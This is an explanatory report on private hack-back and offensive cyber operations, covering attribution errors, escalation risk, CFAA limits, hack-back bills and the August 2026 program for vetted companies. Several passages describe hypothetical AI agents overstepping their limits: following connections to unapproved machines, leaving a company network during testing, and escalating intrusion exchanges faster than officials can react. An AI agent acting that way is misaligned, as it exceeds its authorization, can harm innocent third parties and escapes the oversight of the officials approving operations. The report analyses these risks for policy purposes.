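Within days of the Navy outage, Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote on a security mailing list that it was "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms (Weaver 2003).

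A test on one computer could easily have gone well, because the damage came from many copies searching at once. The FBI's later cleanup commands avoided this danger because they didn't spread from machine to machine. But the decision rule also has to allow for side effects. If a correct strike has a probability *q* of causing damage *D*, its expected benefit is *B* − *qD*. When *H* equals *B* and side effects cancel half the benefit, the defender has to be 67% sure of the target instead of 50%.

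### Doubts about the August 2026 program

These problems came up again on August 12, 2026, when President Trump signed the memorandum that created the program for vetted companies. Nick Carr, a technical director at Microsoft's threat intelligence center, had run the company's intelligence work on cybercrime and ransomware for almost four years. He said his biggest concern was how hard it is to attribute criminal operations: "People are regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important incidents" (quoted in Coker, 2026, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*).

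Part of the difficulty is that criminals divide their work. One group writes the malware, another breaks into companies and sells the access, and a third delivers the ransomware. Finding the Citadel malware kit on a computer doesn't identify the gang that used it.

Carr also thought the program could reduce these errors if it were designed to improve attribution. Under the memorandum, companies gather intelligence and propose operations, and the government reviews the proposals and must direct any operation that goes ahead. Government reviewers may have intelligence that no company has, and the Turla case shows how much such intelligence can matter.

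But a review adds little if the reviewers see only what the company gives them, as the judge in the No-IP case did. Carr also listed certain government agencies among the organizations that can't get attribution right consistently. Reviewers would be more useful if they looked for evidence against the company's conclusion and checked the target's address again on the day of the operation.

### What AI could improve

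An AI agent could do that last check well. The check involves finding out who controls each of 9,875 addresses, whether the address still belongs to the same customer, and whether the machine behind it still behaves like a bot. This is tedious, and people under time pressure will skip some of it. An agent could do much of it using only public records and the defender's own logs, without entering anyone's machine. The earlier arithmetic suggests that a second check could be very valuable, but it doesn't show how accurate an agent's check would be.

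Malware comparison has a mixed track record. Kaspersky's automated system found a match that a person might have missed, but the attackers had planted it for someone to find. Researchers needed to know what the header meant before they could see that it was false. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, found that code similarities had produced many leads but no conclusive attribution. The security company also suspected the conflicting clues might be a false flag.

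A current language model might also be able to do the researchers' part, by reading the program and checking whether the header matches it. Microsoft's use of AI to connect Amadey and StealC makes this more plausible. However, linking two pieces of malware is different from detecting a faked link, and attackers can use the same models to make better fakes.

The evidence for using AI to trace attackers directly is weaker. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (Weinberg, 2025) proposes hiding beacons and fake credentials in files that a thief is likely to steal, with language models generating some of the bait. Weinberg tested prototypes only in simulated attacker environments. A beacon can trace the thief only if the thief opens the file somewhere that allows it to report back. It also identifies whichever machine opened the file, which could belong to a journalist or a police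 officer investigating the theft.

An agent should report separately how confident it is that it has found the right machine and how confident it is that it has identified the culprit. In the Turla case, an honest report might have given 99% for the machine and 50% for the culprit. That would have been enough to ask a hosting firm to close the server, but not to retaliate against Iran.

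## Can a defensive intrusion start a larger conflict?

A defensive intrusion can cause a crisis even when the defender picks the right machine and blames the right group, because whoever discovers the intrusion has to guess its purpose. A government that breaks into a foreign network to protect itself uses much the same methods as one preparing an attack. Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that this ambiguity could draw two countries into a conflict that neither wants.

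### The cybersecurity dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel threatened. The other country then arms itself too, and both may end up less safe.

Buchanan, then a researcher at Harvard, applied this idea to computer networks. A cyberattack designed for a particular system takes a lot of preparation, usually including access to that system, so a country that might want to use one in a war has to break in well beforehand. Countries also break into foreign networks to learn about attacks on themselves. Access gained for one purpose can be used for another. The attackers who wiped computers at Sony and the oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does.

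Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe a defensive intrusion by the NSA to learn more about a group of Chinese hackers who were breaking into American networks. The agency got into the infrastructure the hackers worked through, and then into five of the computers they launched operations from. According to Buchanan, it found source code for the hackers' tools and information on future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. American defenders could use this to stop later intrusions. But if the hackers had discovered the NSA on their computers, they could not have known whether it was there only to protect American networks.

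### From a defensive entry to a government's response

Suppose hackers attack hospitals in country A through a server that belongs to a power company in country B. A's intelligence agency breaks into the server to find out which hospitals are next, and installs a program that copies the hackers' traffic. The agency does not intend to interfere with the power supply.

A few weeks later, after the hackers have moved to another server, the power company's staff find the program. They can see that somebody abroad has full control of the machine, and that it can reach the systems that run the grid. They may not be able to work out why the program is there by studying it, since software used for espionage can easily be used for attack, as a review in ISSF's *Roundtable 10-6* points out.

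B's government now has to decide what A was doing. Buchanan expects the answer to depend on how much B trusts A, how critical the network is and how dangerous B considers intrusions in general. If the two countries are on bad terms, an intrusion near the power grid will look like preparation for an attack. B could ask, but A would claim to be defending its hospitals whether or not that was true. To prove it, A would have to reveal what it knows about the hackers.

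Finally, B has to respond. It could quietly remove the program or expel some of A's diplomats. It could also break into A's power grid to gain a threat of its own, and A might then find that intrusion and face the same question. In a crisis, B might strike first. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a country could mistake espionage for preparation for an attack and respond with a cyber or conventional attack. Analysts worry most about an intruder in the networks that control nuclear weapons.

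B can have reason to respond even if it thinks an attack is unlikely. If a response means a loss of *C* for B but would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth making whenever the probability of an attack exceeds *C*/*L*. If the loss from a blackout would be 50 times the loss from responding, a 2% chance is enough. But removing the program takes little effort and may prevent the attack by itself, so B may gain nothing from a harsher response. This is less reassuring if B suspects that other programs are still hidden in the grid.

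Buchanan also accepts that governments tolerate a good deal of spying. Troops sent across a border to watch for an attack would be an invading force, but when a network intrusion has the same aim, governments treat it as intelligence work, which they all do and expect from others.

### Offending a host, a protector or an ally

A country may object to an intrusion into a server on its territory even if the country has nothing to do with the attacker. When Australia acted against ZServers, which had hosted the stolen Medibank data, Dutch authorities seized the company's equipment in Amsterdam, according to The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* (2026). If Australia had wiped those machines without telling anyone, the Dutch might have discovered an unexplained foreign attack on their territory. The article also warns that letting American companies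 disrupt attackers could fit badly with Australian law and Australia's thresholds for escalation.

Other governments may protect the criminals. The August 2026 program permits operations against a foreign criminal group unless it is part of a government or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction". According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, American intelligence agencies have to show that a group is connected to a government, and without clear intelligence the program presumes it is not. A gang that pays officials to leave it alone, or does them occasional favors, could therefore be a permitted target. Its protectors might see the operation as an attack on their own people. The program bans operations likely to kill anyone or to amount to a use of force, but less serious operations can still anger a government.

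An operation can also harm an ally that is secretly watching the same machine. Suppose a friendly country had wiped one of the five computers that the NSA was using to follow the Chinese hackers. Even though it had hit the right machine and the right people, the NSA would have lost one of its sources on future targets, and the hackers would have learned that somebody had found them. Microsoft's Citadel seizure did similar harm to fellow defenders.

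Agencies try to prevent such clashes by checking with one another beforehand, a process called deconfliction. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20, a secret order of October 2012, required several agencies to vet offensive cyber operations. Officials had to consider whether an operation might compromise other espionage or cyber operations and whether a more conventional one would suit the target better. The directive also treated effects on partner countries and American citizens as a risk. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen describe these rules in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Cato Institute, 2019). They write that in August 2018 President Trump let the military launch operations with what appeared to be little consultation.

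With such a check, an agency may have to reveal its own operation to object to another agency's. One solution is a small office that knows every agency's targets and can tell an agency to stay away from a machine without explaining why. Allies are harder to include, because asking them about an address reveals that the address matters.

A private company can't tell whether an ally is already in a machine, so the government has to check. The check covers only the machines on the list. If an AI agent follows a connection from an approved server to one that isn't on the list, nobody has checked whether an ally is already there. Just Security lists interference with other American cyber operations among the dangers of using such agents.

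### How states have responded so far

Valeriano and Jensen examined 272 publicly documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. In 183 cases, the victim did not retaliate with a cyber operation within a year. In another 54, it retaliated only at a low level, for example by defacing a website. The other 35 drew a more serious response, and 25 of those involved American active defense against repeated Russian and Chinese operations. Much of the stronger retaliation was therefore the kind of counter-intrusion that Buchanan worries about.

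A newer version of the dataset, which Ryan Maness compiled with Valeriano, Jensen and others, contains 433 incidents up to 2020. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* reports that 61% of them were espionage. No incident scored above six on a ten-point severity scale, where ten means mass death.

States have also used cyber operations as a substitute for force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of airstrikes. After a destructive Iranian cyberattack in 2022, Albania went further than most victims do. It considered invoking NATO's mutual defense clause but decided only to expel Iran's diplomats.

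This record is reassuring, though it has gaps. Researchers can count only operations that became public, and the figure of 183 may include victims who responded with sanctions or indictments. A count of direct responses could also miss a slow increase over decades. An essay for the Atlantic Council argues that operations considered risky twenty years ago are now routine. Level-four incidents made up about 20% of the earlier version of the rivalry dataset and 27% of the newer one. The researchers rebuilt the dataset between versions, so a more thorough search may explain some of that increase.

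Valeriano and Jensen argued that restraint had kept the peace and that a US policy of striking first might end it. They also found little benefit to offset the risk, since only 11 of the 272 operations produced even a temporary political concession.

### What people choose in experiments

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in Good Authority on a survey that asked almost 1,100 Americans how their country should respond to an imagined attack on its infrastructure. The attack was a cyberattack, a conventional airstrike or a nuclear attack, and the damage varied. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42% of participants supported responding to a cyberattack with airstrikes, compared with 55% for an airstrike and 62% for a nuclear attack.

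*What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019) describes a larger experiment that Jensen and Valeriano ran in the United States, Russia and Israel. Participants advised one of two fictional nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether a cyber incident had started the crisis and whether the available responses included cyber operations. The table shows the 2,993 answers.

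| Country | De-escalate | Respond proportionally | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Among people who wanted a proportional response, 243 of those without cyber options chose a show of military force, compared with 158 in a group of nearly the same size that had cyber options. Jensen and Valeriano see cyber operations as a way out of a crisis. But the number choosing sanctions against individuals fell just as sharply, from 245 to 155, so people may simply have spread their choices over more options.

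These participants made only the first move, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted to the other side's response. Wargames come closer to showing this. Schneider studied games that American officials played between 2011 and 2016 and found that the officials used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, because they feared that such operations would increase the risk of nuclear war.

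If fear made those officials careful, research showing that cyber operations are fairly safe could make their successors less so. This may already be happening. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), the political scientist Erica Lonergan describes a growing consensus that the United States should worry less about escalation in cyberspace.

The experiments also mostly leave out the problem at the center of Buchanan's argument, which is uncertainty about an intruder's purpose. Participants learn that an attack has happened and how much damage it did, whereas the power company's staff have found only an intruder. The closest test may be a survey of 2,025 people that varied how certain the government was about the culprit. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). That suggests doubt about who was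 responsible can restrain people, but B's government may know that A broke in and still not know why.

No one has yet seen cyber operations in the most dangerous setting, a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes this gap and finds no basis in the research for confidence that they would calm such a crisis or even leave it unchanged. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) offers a way to reconcile this warning with the peaceful record. It argues that cyber operations release pressure in calm times, but that the risk can change quickly when relations between countries do. B might therefore ignore an intrusion in calm times but be badly frightened by the same intrusion during a crisis.

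### Would companies and AI agents be as restrained?

The dataset of rival states excludes incidents involving criminals and other non-state groups, so it provides little evidence about companies. A government that discovers an intruder can weigh the risk of war and choose to protest, impose sanctions or do nothing. A company's staff are responsible for its customers and income, and may know little about what else is happening between the two countries. The foreign government may also assume that an American company is acting for Washington, which would be true of a company working under the August 2026 program.

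On the other hand, companies have good reasons to be timid, since they have offices and employees abroad and can be sued. James Lewis of the think tank CSIS recalls in RUSI's collection that the Obama Justice Department identified an approval process for hack-back, but companies were afraid to use it. Under the new program, the government directs each operation, so a company also can't retaliate on its own. How well this prevents escalation depends on whether officials consider the diplomatic risk or only the technical plan.

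AI agents raise a different worry because they could complete several exchanges before any official heard of the first, whereas states in the historical record had months to decide. Suppose two countries each use an agent that answers every intrusion by entering two of the intruder's machines. If each round takes five minutes, the tenth round involves 1,024 machines and ends 50 minutes after the first response began.

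Nobody has to give an agent such a rule, though. A country could let its agent block traffic and collect evidence on its own network, but require a person's approval before it enters a machine abroad. Even a fast exchange between agents would become a war only if governments chose to treat it as one. Automated responses are older than today's AI. Buchanan describes NSA software on computers around the world that could reset connections, redirect traffic or deliver malicious code when it received a tip. No public evidence shows that it caused escalation, although outsiders might never hear of it if it had.

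Those responses came from a limited set that the NSA had prepared in advance. An AI agent can choose its own next step, so officials know less about what they are approving. Requiring human approval for each new machine would slow escalation and give officials time to check for an ally's operation. It would not prevent the incident at B's power company, where a person approved the first entry and the staff who found the program still had to guess its purpose.

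## What does US law forbid a private defender to do?

An American company that breaks into a thief's rented server to delete its stolen customer files probably commits the same federal crime as the thief. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorization and gets information from it, and it has no exception for self-defense.

### What the CFAA prohibits

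The U.S. Code lists seven CFAA offenses, two of which matter most to a defender. Subsection (a)(2) makes it a crime to obtain information from a "protected computer" by accessing a computer without authorization. Subsection (a)(5) makes it a crime to damage a protected computer by sending a command meant to do damage. It also covers someone who breaks in and causes damage recklessly, or by accident if the damage leads to a loss.

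The definition of "protected computer" includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. That covers nearly everything connected to the internet, including machines abroad if their use affects American commerce or communication. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, so deleting a file can count.

The injured party can also sue within two years if the conduct caused one of several listed harms. The easiest to show is a loss of at least $5,000 in one year, because "loss" includes the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring the system. At $200 an hour, the hosting firm's engineers would reach that amount in 25 hours. In principle the thief could sue too, but he would have to appear in court.

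Subsection (f) exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by American police and intelligence agencies. The FBI can therefore enter infected routers under a Rule 41 warrant, while a company that did the same on its own initiative would break the law. The limits of the exemption are unclear. *Prosecuting the CIA* (Taterka 2016), a law journal article about the agency's intrusion into Senate computers, noted that courts had never decided what "lawfully authorized" means here. The subsection also doesn't mention private companies, which matters for the August 2026 program.

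A company on trial could still raise a general defense, such as necessity, though Congress didn't write one into the CFAA.

### The company's options, one by one

The company can block the server's address on its own firewall without any risk under the CFAA, because it doesn't enter anyone else's machine, but the block doesn't affect files that have already been taken.

Decoys are also fairly safe if they stay on the company's network. Raghavan and colleagues describe thieves who try to trick a chief financial officer into sending them money. The company's staff build a convincing website, invite the thieves to log in and enter their bank details, and record their IP address and browser information. The lawyers consider this low risk but warn against installing anything that keeps transmitting from the visitor's device.

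A beacon that only reports where somebody opened the stolen files is harder to judge. The company could argue that it never accessed the thief's machine, because he copied the file and opened it himself. A prosecutor could reply that the company wrote code to run on another person's computer and obtained information from it. The CFAA defines "exceeds authorized access" but not "access", so its text doesn't settle the question.

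Raghavan and colleagues conclude that a beacon could violate the CFAA if it keeps reporting after the thief has taken the file. The George Washington University task force was less concerned about beacons, but it based its ranking more on risk than on the statute. The company's legal position also weakens as the beacon collects more. Recording what the thief types, for example, could violate the Wiretap Act, the federal law against intercepting communications.

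If the beacon encrypts or wipes the thief's disk, the company has a much weaker defense. One part of subsection (a)(5) covers a company that knowingly "causes the transmission" of code and intends the damage, even if it never accesses the thief's computer. The company might argue that the thief transmitted the file, but that would be hard to maintain if it had planted the code for him to steal.

The company might also find the thief's password in a log on its own network. Finding the password doesn't give the company permission to use it, and reading the server's files would fall under (a)(2). The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021, in the case of a police officer who was paid to look up a license plate. It ruled that people don't break this law by using an account they are entitled to use just because their purpose is improper. That ruling doesn't help a company that never had an account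 on the server. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a conviction for using a current employee's login, even though the employee had consented.

Finally, the company could delete the files and argue that nobody can unlawfully damage their own data. Even if a court agreed, the company would already have entered the server and looked around to find the files, which falls under (a)(2). If it also deleted another customer's records, it would have no such argument under (a)(5).

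| Option | CFAA provision | Maximum prison term for a first offense |
|---|---|---|
| Block the server's address | None | None |
| Use decoys on its own network | None | None |
| Plant a beacon that only reports | Possibly (a)(2) | 1 year, or 5 if aggravated |
| Plant a beacon that does damage | (a)(5) | 1 year, or 10 with a listed harm |
| Log in with a found password | (a)(2) | 1 year, or 5 if aggravated |
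| Delete the files on the server | (a)(2), probably also (a)(5) | 1 year, or 10 with a listed harm |

An (a)(2) offense is aggravated if, for example, the information obtained is worth more than $5,000, which a customer database could easily be. The listed harms for (a)(5) include a loss of $5,000, damage to ten or more computers within a year, and interference with a patient's medical care. If intentional damage to a computer leads to someone's death and the offender was at least reckless about causing it, the maximum sentence is life in prison.

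The server is also abroad, so the company may be breaking that country's law too. Amending the CFAA would not protect the company there.

### What counts as a "defensive measure"

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly permits companies to defend themselves within limits. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company may operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems, or on another organization's with written consent. It may do so "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which includes the CFAA.

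The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) excludes most of what a company would want to do on the thief's server. A defensive measure can't be something that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" somebody else's system or data without consent. This rules out logging in with the found password or using a beacon that wipes the disk. It is again unclear whether a beacon that only reports is allowed. The company put it in its own files, and sending back an address does no substantial harm, but it might still count as unauthorized access.

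The exclusion only denies the measure protection under the 2015 Act and doesn't create a separate crime. If the Act expired, hack-back would still be illegal under the CFAA, and a company could still block a thief at its own firewall. The company would lose other protections, mainly for monitoring network traffic and for sharing threat information with other companies and the government.

The Act could expire. Its ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), it lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025 and again in early 2026. The latest extension, which President Trump signed on September 3, 2026, keeps it in force only until December 11.

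Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In a dispute that isn't about hack-back, Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026).

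### Attempts to change the rule

In October 2017, Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. Nextgov's *House Bill Would Allow Companies to Hack Back* (2017) described it as potentially the largest exception ever made to the CFAA. The bill would have given victims a defense to prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to find out who was behind the attack. The security company Pindrop reported that the sponsors had added permission for victims to destroy any of their own data they found there.

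The sponsors also added safeguards after criticism of an earlier draft. Victims would have had to notify the FBI before acting, identify the target, and explain how they would preserve evidence and avoid damaging intermediary computers that the attacker didn't own. The exemption would also have been temporary.

Even this bill might not have fully protected the company with the stolen files. The thief rents the server, so a court might have treated it as an intermediary computer instead of the attacker's. A defense to prosecution also doesn't by itself stop the hosting firm from suing.

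The 2017 bill did not pass, and Graves introduced a new version in June 2019. According to its findings (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019), only "qualified defenders with a high degree of confidence in attribution" should use these techniques, and they should be extremely cautious about intermediary computers, escalation and the laws of other countries. The bill had 18 cosponsors from both parties and was referred to a House subcommittee 15 days after its introduction, but ProPublica's *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* lists no major action after that.

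More recent bills would revive the privateers' letters of marque and reprisal, which the Constitution lets Congress grant. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the president commission private parties to seize people and property abroad that belonged to cybercriminal enterprises. The private parties would have to post a security bond first. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 4988 (119th) Bill Overview*.

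Senator Mike Lee's Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, introduced in July 2026, focuses on computer operations. The bill's text, published by the U.S. Senate, would let commissioned companies "disrupt, degrade, seize, and repatriate" the assets or infrastructure of a designated cyberthreat outside the United States. A company that violated the terms of its letter would lose its bond, according to his office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*. Representative Tim Burchett introduced a companion bill in the House. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

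Graves would have let victims decide whether to break in, after telling the FBI. Lee would have the president choose the companies and designate the threats, which should keep out the least competent defenders. But seizing a company's bond doesn't automatically compensate a hospital whose server the company wiped by mistake. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* listed liability, insurance, and how to vet companies and approve targets among the unanswered questions about private hack-back.

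### Should victims have a right to hack back?

Raghavan and colleagues open their article with an example that makes a good case for changing the law. An email company has mapped a ransomware gang's servers and found a flaw in the gang's tools that the company could use to send victims their decryption keys. Its employees risk prison if they use the flaw, but while the company waits for the police, some victims may pay a ransom or lose their data.

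Schweikert made a similar point when he introduced his bill, saying "our current tools are failing to keep pace". The complaint that the police are slow is a serious one. For example, the FBI obtained its PlugX warrants almost a year after Sekoia found the group's server.

Supporters also argue that hack-back would deter criminals, and Lee's office lists deterrence among the aims of its bill. Police operations give little reason to expect much deterrence, since botnets and booters often returned soon afterwards. The longest effect in the booter research followed an operation that included arrests, which companies can't make.

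A third argument is that hack-back already happens. eWeek's *U.S. Lawmakers File Bill to Enable Businesses to Pursue Cyber Criminals* reported a claim from Graves's office that skilled defenders were using techniques that were mostly illegal. If so, a legal route with notice to the FBI would at least bring some of this into the open. But Graves sponsored the bill, and companies that break the law have reason to keep quiet, so it's hard to know how common the practice is.

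The main objection is the harm to innocent third parties. Critics of the first draft of Graves's bill warned that companies would hit the wrong targets, damage computers by accident or cause conflict between states. Microsoft knocked No-IP's customers offline even though a judge had approved its action, and no judge would review what a company did on its own.

People often call this vigilantism, and the word fits because the victim would investigate the crime, decide who was guilty and punish them. Notifying the FBI helps only if someone there has the time and information to object.

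Companies may also underestimate how attackers will respond. When the FBI and its partners disrupted Flax Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, the group retaliated with a denial-of-service attack. Raghavan and colleagues report that the hackers gave up once they realized they were attacking the FBI. They might not have stopped if their target had been a private company.

The ransomware example is still hard to dismiss, since sending people their decryption keys could do a lot of good and probably little harm. But the email company needs a quick decision from someone with the authority to permit it. Courts can act quickly. Microsoft got its restraining order against Amadey and StealC the day after it filed suit. A judge can't make a foreign hosting firm obey, so in some cases only an intrusion would work. Even then, there is a stronger case for faster approval than for letting every victim decide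 alone.

### When an AI agent makes the unauthorized access

Companies can legally use AI for much of this work. In one example from Raghavan and colleagues, a company uses Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in ransomware. The company can use what it learns to repair its own infected machines, but using those flaws against the ransomware gang's command servers would violate the CFAA.

The law is less certain when the agent leaves the company's network on its own. Raghavan and colleagues expect that the network operator, the software developer and the organization that deployed the agent could be liable. They cite no court decision on this, and the wording of the CFAA is open to dispute.

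Much depends on intent, because both (a)(2) and the break-in offenses in (a)(5) require that someone "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. If the company tells an agent to get the files back by whatever means it can, and the agent breaks into the rented server, a prosecutor would have a fairly strong argument that the company intended the break-in. If the company had told the agent to stay on its own network and had tried to block outside connections, the same break-in would look more like an accident.

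In the hardest case, which lies between these two, the company deploys the agent even though it had already left the company's network twice during testing. That looks reckless, but the break-in offenses require intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. A civil suit under the CFAA would face the same difficulty, because the plaintiff has to show that somebody violated the statute.

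The injured owner might instead sue the developer for building an agent that was too easy to mislead. The CFAA doesn't allow suits over the "negligent design or manufacture" of computer software, so the owner would probably have to rely on state law, where ordinary negligence may be enough.

Raghavan and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in an agent's decisions and making its actions auditable. The resulting records could help defend a company that had set clear limits, or help convict one whose manager watched the agent enter the thief's server and let it continue.

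## Who may authorize entry into a foreign attacker's systems?

A company that finds its stolen customer files on a foreign server can't legally break in to delete them, but under a new program for vetted companies, it may soon be able to pass the evidence to another company that can. *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the White House memorandum that President Trump signed on August 12, assigns the decision on which operations go ahead to two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

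The program grew out of the national cyber strategy of March 2026, which promised companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) lists the strategy's six pillars, from shaping adversaries' behavior to building a larger cyber workforce. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Yet Another Blog About Cyber Operations*, the strategy did not specify who would be responsible for making progress or what resources they would need. The August memorandum answers some of these questions, but only for operations against foreign criminals.

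### What the two officials can approve

The program belongs to the National Coordination Center, a federal office in Virginia that coordinates agencies' work against cross-border crime. The program covers two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company collects information by secretly entering a system without the owner's permission, for example to read the logs on the thief's server. In an effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data, for example by deleting the stolen files.

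The definition of surveillance includes "manipulation or temporary disruption" that the company needs to enter a system or stay in it, as long as it isn't meant to cause physical effects or make the system less usable. A company approved only for surveillance could therefore change settings on a server, not just read from it.

The two officials, called executive directors, must review every proposed operation and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. That clause seems to require both to sign, but another lets each director approve operations by their own department's personnel after coordinating with the other, so it isn't certain that every operation needs both signatures.

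The directors cannot approve an operation with "Critical Outcomes", meaning one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) notes that the memorandum doesn't settle whether someone more senior could approve one. The word "likely" also allows considerable risk. Suppose wiping a server has a 10% chance of shutting down equipment that keeps a patient alive. Most people wouldn't call a death likely, but few would want the operation to go ahead. Once the directors have approved an operation, a lower threshold applies, and the company must notify the center as soon as it reasonably believes that a critical outcome "may" result.

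The target must be a foreign group that commits cybercrime against Americans or American interests, and the directors must presume that it isn't state-run unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The memorandum excludes only groups that are part of a government or wholly run by one, so even proof that a gang sometimes works for an intelligence service wouldn't exclude it. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the exclusion too broadly, as forbidding operations against state-associated groups.

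The memorandum also requires the operating procedures to let the two departments demand a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would forfeit if it broke its contract with the government. The departments can choose not to demand one, although Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026), in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, write that companies must maintain a bond. Nothing in the text sets the money aside for people harmed by a mistake, and $1 million would provide little compensation if many were harmed. Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains knocked out 1.8 million websites and devices, so $1 million would have come to about 56 cents for each.

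### One operation, from tip to report

Suppose the company with the stolen files hires a security firm that has joined the program and gives the firm the server's address and the logs that led to it. The memorandum allows such commercial agreements if the information comes from the victim's normal business, and the firm must disclose the contract to the coordination center. The victim gets no vote on the operation, and Cooper and Chertoff note that it gets no new legal protection for sharing the data.

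The firm then uses a standard template to write a proposal, which the memorandum calls an operations package. The proposal has to identify the target and show that a foreign criminal group is behind it. A careful firm would probably ask for surveillance first, because it doesn't yet know whether other customers of the hosting company keep data on the same machine.

Other agencies now check the proposal for conflicts with their own work. These agencies include the State and Treasury departments, the Pentagon (which the memorandum calls the Department of War) and the intelligence agencies. The Justice Department also checks whether any part of the proposal requires a court order, for example because the suspected thief is an American. A classified annex governs parts of this process, so outsiders can't tell how demanding it is.

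If the directors approve, the firm enters the server and searches it. It finds the customer files and a saved login for a second machine that seems to hold a backup. Since the approval covers only the first machine, the firm should report the login and propose another operation.

But suppose the firm's software follows the connection automatically, and the second machine turns out to be in Ohio. The firm must stop the operation, carry out "minimization procedures" (which usually means limiting how it keeps and shares data it shouldn't have collected) and notify the center immediately. The center then informs the Justice Department. Cooper and Chertoff find it unclear what the department would do next, or what remedy the machine's owner would have.

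This duty begins only when the company discovers that it has gone too far. The memorandum's three examples all concern Americans or computers under American jurisdiction or control, but they aren't a complete list, so a clinic in Lyon should be covered too if the company strays onto its server. It's less clear what happens if the clinic's address was in the approved package by mistake, since the company would then be doing what the directors told it to do.

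If the login goes unused, the firm can ask to delete the files from the first server. The directors could approve surveillance and deletion together, but separate packages would let them see what is on the machine before anyone erases it. Afterwards, the firm reports what it did and what it learned about the group. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell the server's owner.

### What the text allows an AI agent to do

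The memorandum mentions automation once and doesn't mention AI. It tells the coordination center to use automation "to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", within the law and the memorandum's other requirements. The center is the government office that handles the proposals, so the most natural uses are tasks like sorting packages and checking target lists against each other.

*License to Hack*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reads the clause as general encouragement of automation and warns that AI agents would make operations more likely to exceed their approved limits. The warning is sensible, but the clause neither directs companies to automate their intrusions nor forbids them from doing so.

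The agent's freedom would depend largely on how detailed a package has to be. If the package lists every command, much like the tested command the FBI used to delete PlugX, the agent has little freedom. If it only specifies the removal of one victim's files from a particular server, the agent could choose its own way in and decide which files belong to the victim. Both versions would satisfy a rule that the directors approve every package in writing.

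Cooper and Chertoff add a legal reason for caution. An agent that exceeds its limits is by definition acting outside government supervision, so the company could no longer argue that it was only following government orders.

### What has happened since August

The directors had until October 11 to establish the operating procedures, and they can't approve any operation that doesn't comply with them. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish the procedures, and public reports don't show whether they met the deadline. On October 15, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork. Payment and protection for participating companies remained unresolved. The government can't easily avoid the payment question by asking for volunteers, because federal law generally prohibits officials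 from accepting free services.

The White House office that helped shape the policy has also changed leaders. In November, Trump removed Sean Cairncross as national cyber director after a series of outages and cyberattacks, and nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that the White House will move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, though the announcement gave no completion date. The move could affect the program because the Homeland Security Council has a formal role in writing its procedures.

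As of late November 2026, no operation under the program was publicly known. Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026) lists having "unleashed vetted American companies" against foreign criminals among the administration's achievements, but names no company or target.

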